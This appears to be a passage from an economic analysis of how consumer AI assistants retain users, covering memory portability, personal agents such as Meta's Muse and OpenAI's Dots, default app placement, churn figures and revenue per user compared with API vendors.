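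Consumers can switch AI products quickly when public opinion changes. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War, and Anthropic declined to. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose to about three times their usual level in the week of March 9, and many of those users seemed to switch to Claude, according to Huang. Few companies could have replaced a vendor that fast. Claude's share of daily US app users went from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July, then slipped to 14.4% in August. Politics can't explain all of this growth, since Anthropic had also added features to Claude and advertised it during the Super Bowl.

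### Memory and connected accounts

If an assistant remembers past conversations, its user doesn't have to repeat that they are allergic to nuts, run a small bakery and like short emails. This is within-client learning with one person as the client.

But a rival may soon catch up. On the German news site described earlier, a reader's history added little after about 50 visits. If assistants are similar, a new one could learn most of what matters in under two months of daily use. A long project with hundreds of documents would take longer to rebuild.

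People can also take much of their history with them. ChatGPT has let users download their conversations since 2023. Users can import another assistant's memories into Claude by asking the old assistant to write them down and pasting in the answer. In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to receive, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided, although this may not cover what a company has inferred about them. A language model can read an old chat log immediately, so this data is easier to reuse than a recommendation vendor's click records. The old assistant's main protection is probably that most people won't bother to move their data.

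Connected accounts are more awkward to move than chat history. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that can use people's emails, logins and calendars to carry out tasks (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). A downloaded chat history wouldn't give a rival agent any of this access, so the user would have to connect each account again and repeat any standing instructions. Reconnecting ten accounts at two minutes each would take only twenty minutes, but the user may find it harder to accept giving a second company access to their email.

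### Agents that work without being opened

A personal agent could give consumer products the automatic, repeated use that API vendors already have. If someone tells an agent to buy hiking boots in their size when the price falls below $150, it keeps checking prices whether or not they open the app, much as the boot shop's server keeps calling its fraud-detection API. The agent also receives data on whether the purchase went through, which an ordinary chatbot often doesn't.

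Muse launched in September 2026 and had 10.9 million downloads in 40 days, mostly in the US. 凤凰网's *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026), a Chinese report of Sensor Tower's data, gives its US retention as 30% after seven days and 23% after fourteen, against averages of 19% and 16% for its rivals. Muse therefore kept more of its users in the first week, but in the second it kept only 77% of those who remained, compared with 84% for the rivals. Two weeks is far too short to show whether agents make people stay, and Meta spent an estimated 39% of its October advertising budget on promoting the app.

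OpenAI's Dots, agents that work inside ChatGPT, came out three weeks after Meta's Muse. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100 monthly plan to its $20 one. Dots need a lot of computing, and OpenAI made the change after routing tasks to cheaper models. Heavy use is a problem for a company that sells agents for a flat fee. If a subscriber's computing costs $5 a month, the company keeps $15 of the $20, but if the agent becomes so useful that the cost rises to $25, the company loses $5 a month on one of its most loyal customers. An API vendor that charges by the token earns more when a client uses it more.

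Agents also depend on companies that may not want them. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Dots connect to Slack and Microsoft Teams. The owners of both sell competing AI. Slack's owner has already restricted what other software can copy from Slack, and Amazon limits AI companies' access to its shopping site. Even if a user is very attached to an agent, the companies that hold the user's accounts can make it less useful.

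### What default placement achieves

Google builds Gemini into Android phones. In PYMNTS's data, 73% of people who used dedicated AI platforms on Android used Gemini, compared with 49% on iPhones. The model is the same on both, so the difference reflects placement more than quality, although people who choose Android may also like Google more.

Placement is better at attracting users than at keeping them interested. Meta promotes its assistant in apps with billions of users, and in August Meta AI passed Gemini to become the second most used chatbot app in the US. But Apptopia found that summer that Meta AI's users spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the app, compared with 22 in ChatGPT, and that more than half of them were leaving.

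Microsoft's Copilot is the clearest warning that consumer AI products can lose users quickly. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 17% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used Copilot, nearly three times as many as used Claude. From March to July, the Copilot consumer app's daily US users fell 84%, from 1.1 million to 181,000, and Microsoft then merged it with its business app. Some of those users may have moved to the business version, and phone data misses people who use Copilot on a computer, but Microsoft's reach didn't keep them in the consumer app.

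Other apps have risen and fallen even faster. Lensa, which turned selfies into AI portraits, topped the app charts in December 2022 and faded within months. OpenAI's video app Sora reached a million downloads in less than five days in the fall of 2025, and OpenAI announced its closure the following March. Grok lost 28% of its daily US users between April and June 2026. Frequent users made up a growing share of those who remained, so its revenue may have fallen less than its audience.

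### Companies that sell both ways

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, sells consumer apps for companion chat and video as well as access to its models. According to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, the consumer apps brought in about 71% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, with a gross margin of about 5%. The business that sells model access had a gross margin of about 69%. Both margins exclude the cost of developing models. Selling to consumers explains part of this gap, since most people who use the apps pay nothing, but generating video is also expensive whoever buys it.

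Anthropic had about $3.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, excluding usage-based enterprise sales. Claude had 245 million monthly users around May, according to The American Bazaar (2026). If all of this revenue came from these users, it would be about $2.20 per user per month. This estimate is rough because Claude had fewer users earlier in the year and some of the revenue came from other sources.

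A consumer app can earn a lot from a small audience if its users spend enough. 新浪网's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026) reports that Claude's app has 8% as many users as ChatGPT's but takes in 21.8% of the money. If both percentages are relative to ChatGPT, Claude earns about 2.7 times as much per user. ChatGPT's far larger audience hasn't made OpenAI financially self-sufficient. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion, though much of its spending would be necessary however it sold its models.

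Claude also allows a comparison of stability, since Anthropic sells similar models to consumers and businesses. In August, Claude's daily US app users were 12.4% below their June peak. Anthropic's total revenue still grew in the third quarter, though far more slowly than in the second. The consumer and business sides slowed at about the same time, which suggests a common cause such as the quality of the models. But only the app's audience shrank, so sales to businesses were probably steadier.

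Selling to consumers can't by itself explain why ChatGPT has lasted. Copilot was also a consumer product, relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and had the backing of one of the world's richest companies. But ChatGPT had arrived first and become the name people knew. A startup can't gain that advantage just by selling to the public, and newcomers now seem to have a harder time entering the market. Moore's October 2026 ranking of the most visited AI products included only 11 that had never appeared before, the fewest of any edition.

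A consumer startup would have to replace far more customers than an API vendor with the same revenue. An API vendor with 50 clients that each pay $100,000 a year earns $5 million. If 10% leave each year, it needs five new clients to replace them. A consumer app that charges $20 a month needs almost 21,000 subscribers to earn the same amount. If 5% of its users pay, it needs about 417,000 users, and at ChatGPT's churn rate it would have to find more than 100,000 new users every month. However, the API vendor's clients will bargain harder, and losing the largest could still seriously damage its revenue for the year.
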